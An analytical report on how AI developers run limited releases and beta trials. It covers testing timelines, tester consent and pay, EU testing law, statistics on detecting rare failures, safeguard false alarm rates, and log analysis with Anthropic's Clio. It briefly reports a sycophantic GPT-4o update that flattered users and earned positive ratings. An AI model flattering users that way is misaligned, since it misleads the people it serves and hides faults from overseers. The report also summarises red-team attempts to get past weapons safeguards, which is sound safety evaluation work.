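Anthropic says that not all the feedback was glowing and that early testers shape the version it releases. But its article, unsurprisingly for a marketing piece, includes no examples of faults they found or changes that followed, so there is no public evidence that the customers found anything a red team had missed. In a few days, Anthropic could presumably have chosen between candidate versions or adjusted the model's instructions, but it would have had little time to retrain the model.

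Outside safety testers were also short of time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Opus 4.6. miclchen used Opus 4.6 to research the list of timelines, then spot-checked it. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, declined to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations.

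### How the terms change behaviour

A usage cap changes the mix of requests as well as their number. If testers get ten messages a day, they will probably save them for questions that matter, so trivial requests and long conversations will look rarer than they would be without the cap. While Microsoft limited Bing chat to five turns, it could not see whether its other fixes would have worked in longer conversations. Free and unlimited access has the opposite effect, since people may make fifty videos they would never have paid for.

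Rules about permitted tasks can hide demand. A beta that forbids medical questions may record few of them, although the public will ask them anyway, as early users of GPT-4V did. A developer that blocks a function should therefore count the attempts to use it. The first week's count is probably the most informative, because people stop trying once they learn that the function is blocked. Even an accurate count measures only demand, not how well the model would have performed.

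Confidentiality protects an unreleased product from competitors, and a short silence can keep testers' judgements independent, as at bolt.new. But a longer silence stops testers from comparing findings and outsiders from hearing about faults. A reasonable agreement would have an end date and let testers report serious harm to the authorities at any time.

People who know somebody may read their chats will presumably ask fewer embarrassing questions. Monitoring can also affect legitimate work. Fortune reported that, for higher-risk cases in GPT-5.6, a larger model would review the conversation and could withhold a reply. A security researcher who knew this might have reworded harmless requests to avoid being blocked, which would make the false alarm rate look lower than it was.

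Secret monitoring would avoid this distortion, but it would deceive the testers, and in the EU it would probably break data protection law. It seems better to tell testers they are being monitored and then measure the effect. If personal or medical questions are much rarer in the trial than in production traffic from an earlier product, the testers may be holding back, although they may also differ from the earlier product's users.

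### Consent and the privacy of logs

Testers can't give meaningful consent unless they know what the developer will collect and who will look at it. Beta users often give up more data than others. According to Mozilla's guide for testers, Firefox Beta sends anonymised usage statistics by default, unlike the ordinary release. In a post about its experiments, Mozilla says the released version gives it only "partial insight". Mozilla therefore has fuller data about beta users, who are less representative, than about users of the released version.

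Mozilla sorts its data into four categories, from technical data to highly sensitive data that can identify a person. Chatbot data is harder to sort, because someone who pastes in a letter from their doctor may include both their address and their diagnosis in one message.

A developer can protect testers' privacy by having a model read the logs instead of staff. Quartz reported that OpenAI studied 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations this way, and that no human saw the messages. This method works well for counting known kinds of use, but someone may have to read some conversations in full to discover unexpected ones. The developer could ask a smaller group of testers for separate permission, though those who agree will probably have less to hide than those who refuse.

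The testers' consent does not cover anybody else. A tester can accept the risk that an agent will delete their files, but cannot consent on behalf of the customers it might email. Similarly, Martin Luther King Jr.'s family had not agreed to the videos that Sora 2's users made of him. Developers can reduce such risks by starting with tasks that can be undone and by giving outsiders a way to complain.

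### Pay, and the Sora artists' protest

In 2024, OpenAI gave about 300 artists early access to the first version of Sora. On 26 November, some of them posted a tool on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, that let anyone make videos using the artists' access. In the open letter *DEAR CORPORATE AI OVERLORDS*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues objected that hundreds of artists were providing unpaid bug testing and feedback to a company valued at $150 billion.

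OpenAI planned to screen films by a few of the artists, chosen through a competition, as a reward. It also required the artists to get its approval before sharing any video, which the protesters took as a sign that the programme was mainly about publicity. They said they objected only to how OpenAI had run the programme, not to AI as a tool for art.

OpenAI shut off access for all the artists after three hours. It could do this because the group had not leaked the model itself (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*). A spokesperson replied that participation was voluntary, "with no obligation to provide feedback or use the tool", and that OpenAI would keep supporting artists through free access, grants and events. According to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), OpenAI added that artists only had to use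 Sora responsibly and keep confidential details to themselves during development.

The reply answers any suggestion that OpenAI forced people to work, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about pay. In the same statement, OpenAI said that hundreds of artists had helped it prioritise features and safeguards, which sounds like work that a company would normally pay for. But fewer than twenty named artists and groups signed the original letter, along with an unknown number of anonymous testers, so it is unclear how many of the 300 felt exploited, and many may have considered free access a good deal.

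Pay also affects who takes part. An unpaid trial favours people with spare time or a professional reason to be on good terms with the developer, and those people may be reluctant to criticise it. Paying for each bug would attract bug hunters, whose behaviour is closer to red-teaming than to ordinary use. A sensible compromise is to pay for assigned tasks, such as interviews and written reports, and let people use the product as they like the rest of the time. The developer should pay the same for a bad review as for a good one.

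### The EU's rules on real-world testing

EU law governs some of these questions if the system is "high-risk". High-risk systems include AI for purposes such as screening job applicants, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The law's testing rules don't cover an ordinary chatbot beta unless the developer intends the chatbot for one of those purposes.

Under Article 60 of the EU AI Act, a developer that wants to test a high-risk system in real-world conditions before putting it on the market must submit a plan to a national authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the developer can treat the plan as approved, unless national law doesn't allow approval by silence. The test can last up to six months, and the developer can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible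 to reverse and disregard the system's decisions. The developer must report serious incidents and is liable for damage under the usual laws.

*Article 61* of the EU AI Act requires a company testing software that ranks job applications, for example, to tell applicants the test's purpose and expected length, and how to ask for the ranking to be disregarded. Applicants must consent before they take part, and the company must document their consent and give them a copy. They can refuse, or withdraw later, without giving a reason or being disadvantaged. Police can test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm the people involved, and their personal data must be deleted afterwards.

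These are good protections, but they make the sample less representative. Applicants who expect software to treat them unfairly are probably more likely to refuse. Those who withdraw can also have their personal data deleted, so the developer may lose the records of the people it treated worst. The developer should at least keep an anonymous count of refusals and withdrawals, since a high number would be a warning.

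The EU amended the rules shortly before they took effect. Article 60 originally covered only a list of sensitive uses such as hiring and policing. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, extended it to some regulated products, including medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states allow tests of AI in other products, such as cars and aircraft, under their own frameworks. Article 60a keeps most of the protections, including consent, but drops the requirement that decisions be reversible, which would make little sense for cars because their movements can't be undone.

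Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* confirms that Article 60 has applied since 2 August 2026. But the same amendments postponed the main duties for high-risk systems on the market to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. On the face of it, a company could sell its job-application software until December 2027 with fewer obligations under the Act than if it first tested the software on a few hundred consenting applicants. Data protection and employment law would still apply, but for the next year the Act gives a cautious developer little incentive to begin with a small test.

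## Calculating what a trial of a given size can detect

Suppose a developer recruits 1,000 people who resemble its future users, and each has 10 conversations a day with a new chatbot for 14 days. That makes 140,000 conversations. The developer can use simple probability to work out which problems a trial of this size is likely to expose.

### The chance of seeing a problem at least once

Let $p$ be the probability that a conversation contains a particular problem. If conversations are independent, all $n$ of them are free of the problem with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one case is

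$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

For a problem that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, this chance is 75%, assuming reviewers recognise every case they see. If they recognise only a share $s$, $sp$ replaces $p$ in the formula, and with $s = 0.5$ the chance falls to 50%.

| Problem occurs once in | Chance of at least one case | Chance if reviewers recognise half | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of a case | Cases per day at 100 million conversations a day |
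|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 99.9% | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 75% | 50% | 300,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 13% | 7% | 3 million | 100 |
| 10 million | 1.4% | 0.7% | 30 million | 10 |

The trial will almost certainly produce the problems in the first row and will probably miss those in the last two. (Replaying recorded conversations has a similar limit.)

For rare problems, doubling $s$, the share of cases that reviewers recognise, helps as much as doubling the number of conversations, and it may cost much less. In the trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, $s$ was presumably close to zero for anyone relying on users' ratings, so a larger trial would have produced more flattery and more positive ratings without making the problem much easier to detect.

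A single case shows that a problem exists, but it is a poor guide to how common the problem is. If one case is found in 140,000 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 1 in 5.5 million to 1 in 25,000.

### When the trial finds nothing

If nobody sees a single case, the problem may still be fairly common. To find out how common, we can look for the rate at which a trial of this size would come up empty only 5% of the time:

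$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. No cases in $n$ trials gives a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$ on the true rate.

For 140,000 conversations, the bound is about 1 in 47,000. If the released chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day, that still allows about 2,100 cases a day, or 4,300 if reviewers recognise only half of them. These are upper bounds, not estimates, and the true number could be zero. Whether 2,100 is acceptable depends on the problem. Most developers could accept that many wrong dates, but not that many users being encouraged to harm themselves.

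### Why the number of users matters

These calculations treat the 140,000 conversations as if each came from a different person, but each tester contributes 140 of them. A tester who runs into a problem once is more likely than others to run into it in another conversation. For example, if someone asks the chatbot about their medication every evening, it can make the same kind of mistake many times.

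Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which such clustering inflates the variance of an estimate. If every user has $m$ conversations and the correlation between two conversations by the same user is $\rho$, then

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With $m = 140$ and $\rho = 0.05$, this is $1 + 139 \times 0.05 = 7.95$. Dividing 140,000 by 7.95 gives an effective sample of about 17,600, so the trial is about as informative as 17,600 conversations, each with a different person. As a rough guide, putting that number into the rule of three raises the upper bound from 2,100 cases a day to about 17,000.

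Even a correlation of 0.05 matters when a problem is rare. Suppose one user in 5,000 is prone to the problem and has it in 5% of conversations, and nobody else ever does. The overall rate is still 1 in 100,000, and the correlation is 0.05. If the cohort includes such a person, the trial will almost certainly produce a case, and probably about seven. But a cohort of 1,000 includes such a person only 18% of the time, so the chance of seeing the problem is 18% instead of 75%.

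The same reasoning applies to people who are unusually easy to harm. If one user in 2,000 is vulnerable to, say, a chatbot that encourages delusions, the chance that the cohort includes at least one is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{2000}\right)^{1000} \approx 39\%$$

The number of conversations does not appear in this formula, so running the trial for another month would not raise the 39%. It would also add little to the effective sample, which cannot exceed 20,000 with 1,000 users and a correlation of 0.05. Spreading the same 140,000 conversations over more people would help much more.

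| Users | Conversations each | Design effect | Effective sample | Chance of including a 1-in-2,000 user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 140 | 7.95 | 17,600 | 39% |
| 2,000 | 70 | 4.45 | 31,500 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 14 | 1.65 | 84,800 | 99% |

Faults that develop over weeks of heavy use may not appear in the last row's 14 conversations, and that design also exposes more people to the unfinished product. The developer has to guess the correlation until it has data, though logs from an earlier product should give a reasonable estimate.

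### Blocked requests and missed attacks

A trial is well suited to testing whether safeguards hinder legitimate users, as OpenAI hoped to do with its GPT-5.6 preview, but much less suited to testing whether they stop attackers.

Suppose each of the 140,000 conversations is one request, and one request in 10,000 is an attempt at misuse. The safeguard catches 95% of misuse and has a false alarm rate of 0.5%.

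| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 13.3 | 0.7 | 14 |
| Legitimate requests | 700 | 139,286 | 139,986 |

With 700 false alarms, the developer can estimate the false alarm rate quite precisely. The 95% interval runs from about 0.46% to 0.54%, and the design effect of 7.95 widens it only to between 0.4% and 0.6%. The blocked users will probably complain, which makes these cases easy to find.

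The 139,000 allowed requests would contain, on average, less than one missed attack. Staff who read a random 1,000 of them would have about a 0.5% chance of finding one. Even a perfect review of the whole log would reveal little about the safeguard's catch rate, because a safeguard that catches 95% of attacks has about a 49% chance of catching all 14, and one that catches only 81% still has about a 5% chance. The real trial would probably be even less informative, since the 14 attempts could easily come from two or three people, and a cohort of trusted customers might make none.

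Red-teamers can make as many attacks as they have time for. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. This does not show how often the public will get past the safeguards, but it is far more evidence about missed attacks than 14 attempts in a beta.

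This imbalance could lead a developer to a bad decision. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately blocks some probably harmless requests, because a wider "safety margin" lets fewer harmful ones through. After the trial above, the staff would have 700 examples of harmless requests the margin blocked, but almost no examples of harmful ones it stopped. If they looked only at the trial, they would nearly always conclude that they should loosen the safeguard.

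### Published false alarm rates

Several figures from Anthropic show how realistic the assumed 0.5% is. The company's constitutional classifiers are separate models that block requests or replies according to written rules on what is allowed. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduced a later Anthropic technique, in which Claude is prompted after each reply to judge whether the conversation involved a harmful request. The last column applies each figure to the trial, counting each conversation as one request or session.

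| Safeguard | Published rate | What the rate counts | Number in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| First constitutional classifiers, early 2025 | 0.38% | Requests refused | 532 |
| Improved version, December 2025 | 0.05% | Requests refused | 70 |
| Claude Fable 5's classifiers, June 2026 | Under 5% | Sessions in which a classifier triggered | Under 7,000 |
| Self-assessment on Fable 5, October 2026 | 1% | Harmless conversations flagged | 1,400 |

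The refusal rate of 0.05% is nearly eight times lower than the earlier 0.38%, but only modestly lower than the 0.073% of production traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older system refused. The 0.05% also includes any requests that the classifier was right to block. These hardly matter at a refusal rate of 0.5%, but if one request in 10,000 were misuse, about 13 of the 70 refusals in the trial would be correct.

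Cunningham and colleagues got the 0.05% figure from a shadow deployment, in which a classifier runs on real traffic without affecting what users see. A developer with an existing product can therefore estimate how often a new safeguard would trigger without running a beta or blocking anybody. Like replay, this doesn't show how people would react to being blocked.

The figure for Fable 5 is much higher partly because its classifiers cover more subjects, including cybersecurity and most biology, and partly because it counts sessions rather than requests. If each session has 20 requests and blocks fall at random, a block in 5% of sessions means that only about 0.26% of requests are blocked. Anthropic said at the launch that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, which then went to a less capable model.

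Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August the company rewrote the biology classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users of the next version, Fable 5.1, could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Neither reduction can be applied directly to the original 5%, because that figure combines all the subjects. Anthropic also acknowledged that Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of its Opus 5 model.

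The October figure is for flagging conversations, so a false alarm need not interrupt anyone. At a false alarm rate of 1%, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Zhang and colleagues use that classifier as the standard, so these percentages don't account for misuse that both systems miss. At 100 million conversations a day, a 1% rate would produce about a million false flags. Nobody could read them all, so Claude also gives each conversation a priority score for human review.

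An average false alarm rate can hide the fact that a safeguard is nearly unusable for a small group. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version, reports a false alarm rate of 1.50% on one set of chemistry questions and 26.05% on a harder set. Suppose that one of the 1,000 testers is a research chemist and all 140 of her conversations resemble the harder questions. The classifier would block about 36 of them, but this would add less than 0.03 percentage points to the overall rate. Larger classifiers generally did better on such questions, so the 26% may be out of date.

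Blocks can also cluster by organisation. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that one Fable 5 safeguard, aimed at the development of competing AI models, would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations send an average amount of traffic, the safeguard affects at least 30% of their requests. A preview with 20 randomly chosen organisations would have at most a 2% chance of including one of them.

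### Extrapolating to rarer behaviour

The rule of three uses only the fact that nothing went wrong. A developer can learn more from the same trial by measuring how close each conversation came to going wrong. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to do this and to predict failures in a deployment up to about a thousand times larger than the test.

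Because a model's replies vary, every prompt has some probability $q$, called its elicitation probability, of producing a given bad response. One harmless reply doesn't distinguish a prompt with $q = 0$ from one with $q = 0.01$, but a few hundred replies usually will. For some behaviours, the developer can also calculate $q$ directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

The method then looks at the riskiest prompts. Jones and colleagues give each prompt a score of $-\log(-\log q)$ and take the ten highest. They plot these scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, fit a straight line and extend it. This is equivalent to assuming that the highest elicitation probability to expect among $n$ prompts, $q_n$, follows

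$$-\log q_n = c\,n^{-k}$$

where the fitted line determines $c$ and $k$. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

For example, suppose that the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of $10^{-8}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. Multiplying the number of prompts by ten halves the exponent. If that continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of $10^{-2}$, or 1%, and the worst of 100,000 will have $10^{-1}$, or 10%. A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no failures and no reason to worry.

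From such forecasts, the developer can also estimate the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of $n$ prompts once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - q_i)$$

This is the formula from the start of the section, except that each prompt now has its own probability.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000.

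The average error was larger than this suggests, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A minority of the forecasts must therefore have been off by a factor of thousands, though mostly for probabilities so small that the absolute error was tiny. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It was also more dangerous because it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

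Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other wordings. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each prompt and checked them for a telltale keyword. In that test, the method predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time, and it was right in 75% of cases.

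They also tried prompts that were not attacks. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet roles such as sales or medical assistant and asked multiple-choice questions in which one answer was bad, for example a way to gain power. The average error in forecasting the highest probability of a bad answer was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But the advantage was much smaller when no role in the small test had made the bad answer the more likely choice, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The errors were then 0.14 and 0.18.

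Using the method to forecast one day of 100 million conversations from the 1,000-user trial would mean extrapolating to about 700 times the trial's size, which is within the three orders of magnitude that Jones and colleagues tested. Forecasting a month would mean extrapolating to over 20,000 times its size, which is beyond that range. They expect the method to work over longer ranges but have not shown this. A staged release makes the problem easier, because the developer can forecast only the next stage and then check the result. The computation required may be a bigger obstacle, since generating 100 new replies to each of the trial's 140,000 conversations would produce 14 million replies, although the developer could stop early with conversations that show little risk.

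The method also assumes that the prompts in the test and the deployment come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest using a beta to collect realistic prompts, but acknowledge that people may change what they ask over time and that attackers adapt to the model. Resampling replies also does not add users. If the cohort does not include the one person in 2,000 whom the chatbot could seriously harm, the developer has none of that person's conversations to resample.

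## Collecting evidence with open feedback, usage logs and structured tests

Even if a trial is large enough to produce a problem, somebody has to notice it. The share of cases that reviewers recognise, $s$ in the earlier calculations, depends mostly on how the developer collects evidence. A tester who gets a wrong answer might write a complaint, press the thumbs-down button, mention it in an interview two weeks later or never realise it was wrong.

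| Instrument | What it records | Main cost | What it misses | Can someone repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text reports | A tester's own description of a problem | Staff time to read and sort them | Faults that testers don't notice or don't bother to report | No, because it depends on who chooses to write |
| Ratings | A score for a reply or for the product | Very little | The reason for the score, and harm that users like or can't see | Yes, with the same question and similar users |
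| Interviews and diaries | What people were trying to do, and what happened afterwards | Several staff hours per person | Rare problems, and whatever people forget or hide | Partly: the questions stay the same, but the answers wander |
| Sampled logs | The exact requests and replies | Minutes per conversation, and some of the users' privacy | Rare problems, and anything outside the chat | Yes, with a random sample and written definitions |
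| Automatic grouping of logs | Common topics and patterns | A small computing bill | Rare behaviour | Roughly, because the groups change from run to run |
| Assigned tasks with recruited users | Whether people complete a task correctly | Recruitment, pay and preparation | Uses that nobody assigned | Yes, with similar people |
| Scripted red-teaming | Whether a fixed list of attacks works | Experts' time to write the script | Innocent uses and new attacks | Yes, until the developer trains against the script |

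### Why a developer needs both open and structured methods

Free-text reports are an inexpensive way to learn about problems that nobody at the company had listed. But people report what they notice and dislike. If a beta produces 50 complaints about slow replies and one about a made-up drug dose, slow replies are not necessarily 50 times as common, because other users who were given a made-up dose may not have checked it.

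With structured tests, a developer can give two versions of a model the same tasks and measure any change in the error rate, such as a fall from 4% to 2%. Complaints cannot show such a change, no matter how many there are. But the tests cover only the errors on their list, and the list can contain mistakes. OpenAI's refusal tests of GPT-4V, for example, could not have shown how much blind users wanted descriptions of faces.

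Ratings are open to everyone and easy to compare, but they don't show why a user chose them. Users also gave good ratings to the sycophantic behaviour of a GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew.

Interviews can supply the explanation, and diaries can record mistakes that testers discover later. A tester who relies on a wrong opening time learns of the error when she finds the place closed, hours after she might have pressed the thumbs-down button. Both methods take a lot of staff time. If each one-hour interview takes another two hours to prepare and write up, 20 interviews take 60 hours. A group of 20 will also probably not include anyone who has had a rare problem.

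Interviewees also forget things and may be polite to the company that gave them early access. One remedy is to compare their answers with how they use the model. Anthropic says it may combine people's answers from its interview programme, Anthropic Interviewer, with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude. It may also compare repeat participants' answers over time to see how their views change.

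Red-teaming can be open or structured. An open exercise may find something new, but another team may not find it again. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found that past exercises differed in the threats they considered, the people and resources they used, and what happened to the results. Success rates from different exercises are therefore hard to compare. Using a fixed script makes them comparable, but it tests only known attacks.

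### The deleted files in Windows 10

Microsoft released a Windows 10 update on 2 October 2018 and paused it within days because some people had lost their files. Its beta testers, called Windows Insiders, had already reported the problem through the Feedback Hub app. Some of their reports were up to three months old, according to a sample that OnMSFT reproduced. Fortune (2018) reported that nobody had flagged the reports because the problem seemed to affect only a few users.

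The bug came from an attempt to fix a minor problem that users had reported. Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) explains that Windows lets people move folders such as Documents to another drive. After the previous update, some users who had done this complained about extra, empty copies of these folders. Microsoft wrote code to remove the empty copies, but combined with another change, this code deleted the original folders and any files still in them. Microsoft then failed to recognise this more serious fault in later complaints.

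Microsoft estimated that losses occurred in one in 10,000 installations. At that rate, a beta with 30,000 installations would have a 95% chance of producing at least one case. The trial was large enough to reveal the problem, since the Insiders had produced several cases.

According to Windows Central's *How a major bug in the Windows 10 October 2018 Update slipped past Microsoft*, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, engineers had read the reports but mistaken them for an older, harmless problem. For two years, a few people a month had told Microsoft that an update had deleted their files. Microsoft found that Windows had signed some of them in to a temporary account, where the documents folder looked empty, while their files were safe in their usual account. It added a message to explain this. When Insiders later described real deletions in the same words, the engineers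 assumed they already knew the cause.

Microsoft responded by changing the feedback form, which until then had no field for severity. OnMSFT presumed that the Windows team used upvotes to judge how many people a bug affected. From 9 October, testers could also indicate a problem's impact and severity. Microsoft expected this to help it monitor the most serious issues "even when feedback volume is low". According to Windows Central, the scale runs from one to ten, and many testers will probably exaggerate.

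A severity score helps teams decide what to read first, but it would not have prevented this mistake. Someone who thinks all their documents are gone will choose ten whether the files are deleted or merely in another account. A follow-up question, such as whether the files reappeared after signing in again, would have separated the two groups. In a chatbot beta, "It got the date wrong" could likewise mean that the model misread a document, relied on old information or made something up, so the form should let testers attach the conversation.

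Microsoft's overall ratings gave no warning of the bug either. Microsoft's *Windows 10 Quality approach for a complex ecosystem* (2018) reported that calls and chats to customer service had fallen steadily for three years, and that the previous update had the highest Net Promoter Score of any version of Windows 10. This score is the percentage of users who would promote a product minus the percentage who would criticise it. If the bug had turned every affected user from a promoter into a critic, the score would have fallen by 0.02 points on a scale from −100 to 100.

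Microsoft has since described fixed measures of quality that it builds from diagnostic data and feedback. In one example, the average time to connect to Wi-Fi was 1.503 seconds over 101.1 million connections, well within the goal of three seconds. This figure measures connection time very precisely, but it would not detect other faults, such as the loss of a user's documents.

### Reading the logs

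Logs can capture problems that users don't notice, which is why OpenAI sampled them to study the early use of GPT-4V. But reading them all can take too long. At two minutes each, the 140,000 conversations in the earlier example of a 1,000-person trial would take one person about 4,700 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. A random sample of 1,000 would take about 33 hours, but would have only about a 10% chance of including a problem that occurs once in 10,000 conversations.

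Anthropic built a tool called Clio to find patterns in many more conversations without having staff read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. Staff choose a sample of conversations. If they sample individual replies, long conversations are more likely to get in, so they sample whole conversations when they want long and short ones to count equally.
2. A small, cheap Claude model reads each conversation and answers set questions, such as what the user wanted, while leaving out private details. Ordinary software counts simple things, such as the number of turns.
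3. Another model converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.
4. A standard algorithm called k-means sorts these lists into groups. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each list to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats until the groups settle.
5. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few users.
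6. A stronger Claude model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and short description.
7. A final check removes any description that contains private information. Clio then arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from broad subjects to narrow ones, which staff can explore on a map.

For example, one person might ask for a caption for a video about small businesses and another for a caption for a holiday photo. Clio could put both in a group about social media captions, inside a larger one about digital marketing. Staff would see the group's size and description, but neither conversation.

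Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, including $45 for the small model that reads them. At that rate, processing all 140,000 conversations in the trial would cost about $68.

### How far to trust the groups

For Clio's best-known accuracy test, Claude wrote 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 subjects in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right subject, while random guessing would get 5%. On a similar set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, Clio got 84% right. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that Claude's evasiveness about such subjects made both the conversations and the summaries worse.

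These figures are weaker evidence that Clio can discover unknown problems than they seem. In this test, the researchers gave Clio the list of correct subjects and had it match its small groups to them, but a developer looking for unknown problems has no such list. The researchers also ran Clio without the list and judged the results by eye. Most of the groups were sensible, but Clio put many questions about geopolitics into a group labelled as explaining complex topics and fixing technology problems, where an analyst could easily overlook a new political use.

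People also checked Clio's work on real conversations. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical group did not clearly belong there. The summaries were weakest for long conversations on several subjects, where Clio sometimes left out requests. Clio also assigns each conversation to only one group, although Anthropic estimated in 2026 that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover more than one subject.

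By then Anthropic had renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups design studies with it. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. A Stanford group found that people delegated consequential work to Claude in over half of the conversations, more than earlier research had suggested. Anthropic acknowledged that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The outside researchers tested their questions on WildChat, the public collection of chats, where they could check the answers, but some questions that worked well there still gave misleading results on Claude's traffic.

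Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns particularly about questions that force an answer. If a researcher asks what each conversation reveals about the user's attitude to running, Claude may infer from a request for book recommendations that the user prefers sitting still. If asked what Claude did wrong, it will find a fault, however small, in every conversation. Anthropic recommends offering an answer such as "nothing notable". Claude's descriptions can also be exaggerated, for example by calling a correct answer "overconfident" because it contained no hedging.

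Two runs on the same data produce different groups of conversations, so a group that grows from 2% to 3% of conversations may not reflect any change in what people do. Anthropic recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and the open-ended groups to understand what each category contains. It also notes that the published accuracy figures apply only to the subjects of conversations, because the original tests did not cover judgements about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions.

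### Privacy, rare problems and product launches

Tamkin and colleagues used an automated checker to look for private information at each stage of a run on 5,000 conversations. It found some in about 10% of the original conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. In 2026, privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results of the three outside studies. They identified no users, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. However, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, extracted private medical details from up to 65% of the artificial chats they targeted in a local copy of Clio.

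The minimum group size protects privacy but makes Clio less useful for a small beta. If the minimum were 50 conversations, a problem would have to occur in at least one in 2,800 conversations to form its own group in the 140,000-conversation trial. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

For safety work, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. In one run, Clio found a large group of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but together they exposed a network of automated accounts, which Anthropic banned. A reviewer reading a random sample would probably have seen only one of these requests and missed the pattern.

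Clio can also expose false alarms. Tamkin and colleagues compared the groups of conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged most often with another model's ratings of how worrying they were. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, programming questions related to security and, in a case few red-teamers would have thought to test, the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* characters.

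In October 2024, Anthropic launched a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. It had red-teamed the model but did not expect to have foreseen every risk, so it ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude controlled a computer. Anthropic says the results helped it refine its safeguards and act against accounts that broke its rules. It did not say what it found, so readers cannot judge whether Clio revealed anything the red team had missed.

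There is less evidence from limited releases. A web page, also titled *Clio*, summarises part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It says that Anthropic used the tool during the model's external access programme to study the model's apparent emotions rather than its users' problems.

### What NIST's pilot found at each level

Logs record what people chose to do, so it is hard to use them to compare two products whose users want different things. Giving everyone the same task removes this difference. NIST's ARIA pilot did this with its trip planner, television guide and meal planner. According to NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), the fixed prompts were meant to confirm that an application could do what its makers claimed.

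There were only 16 fixed prompts, which an engineer typically ran from a script. Three were about the series *Friends*, five about a trip to Baltimore and eight about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including one that asked for them "the more raw, the better".

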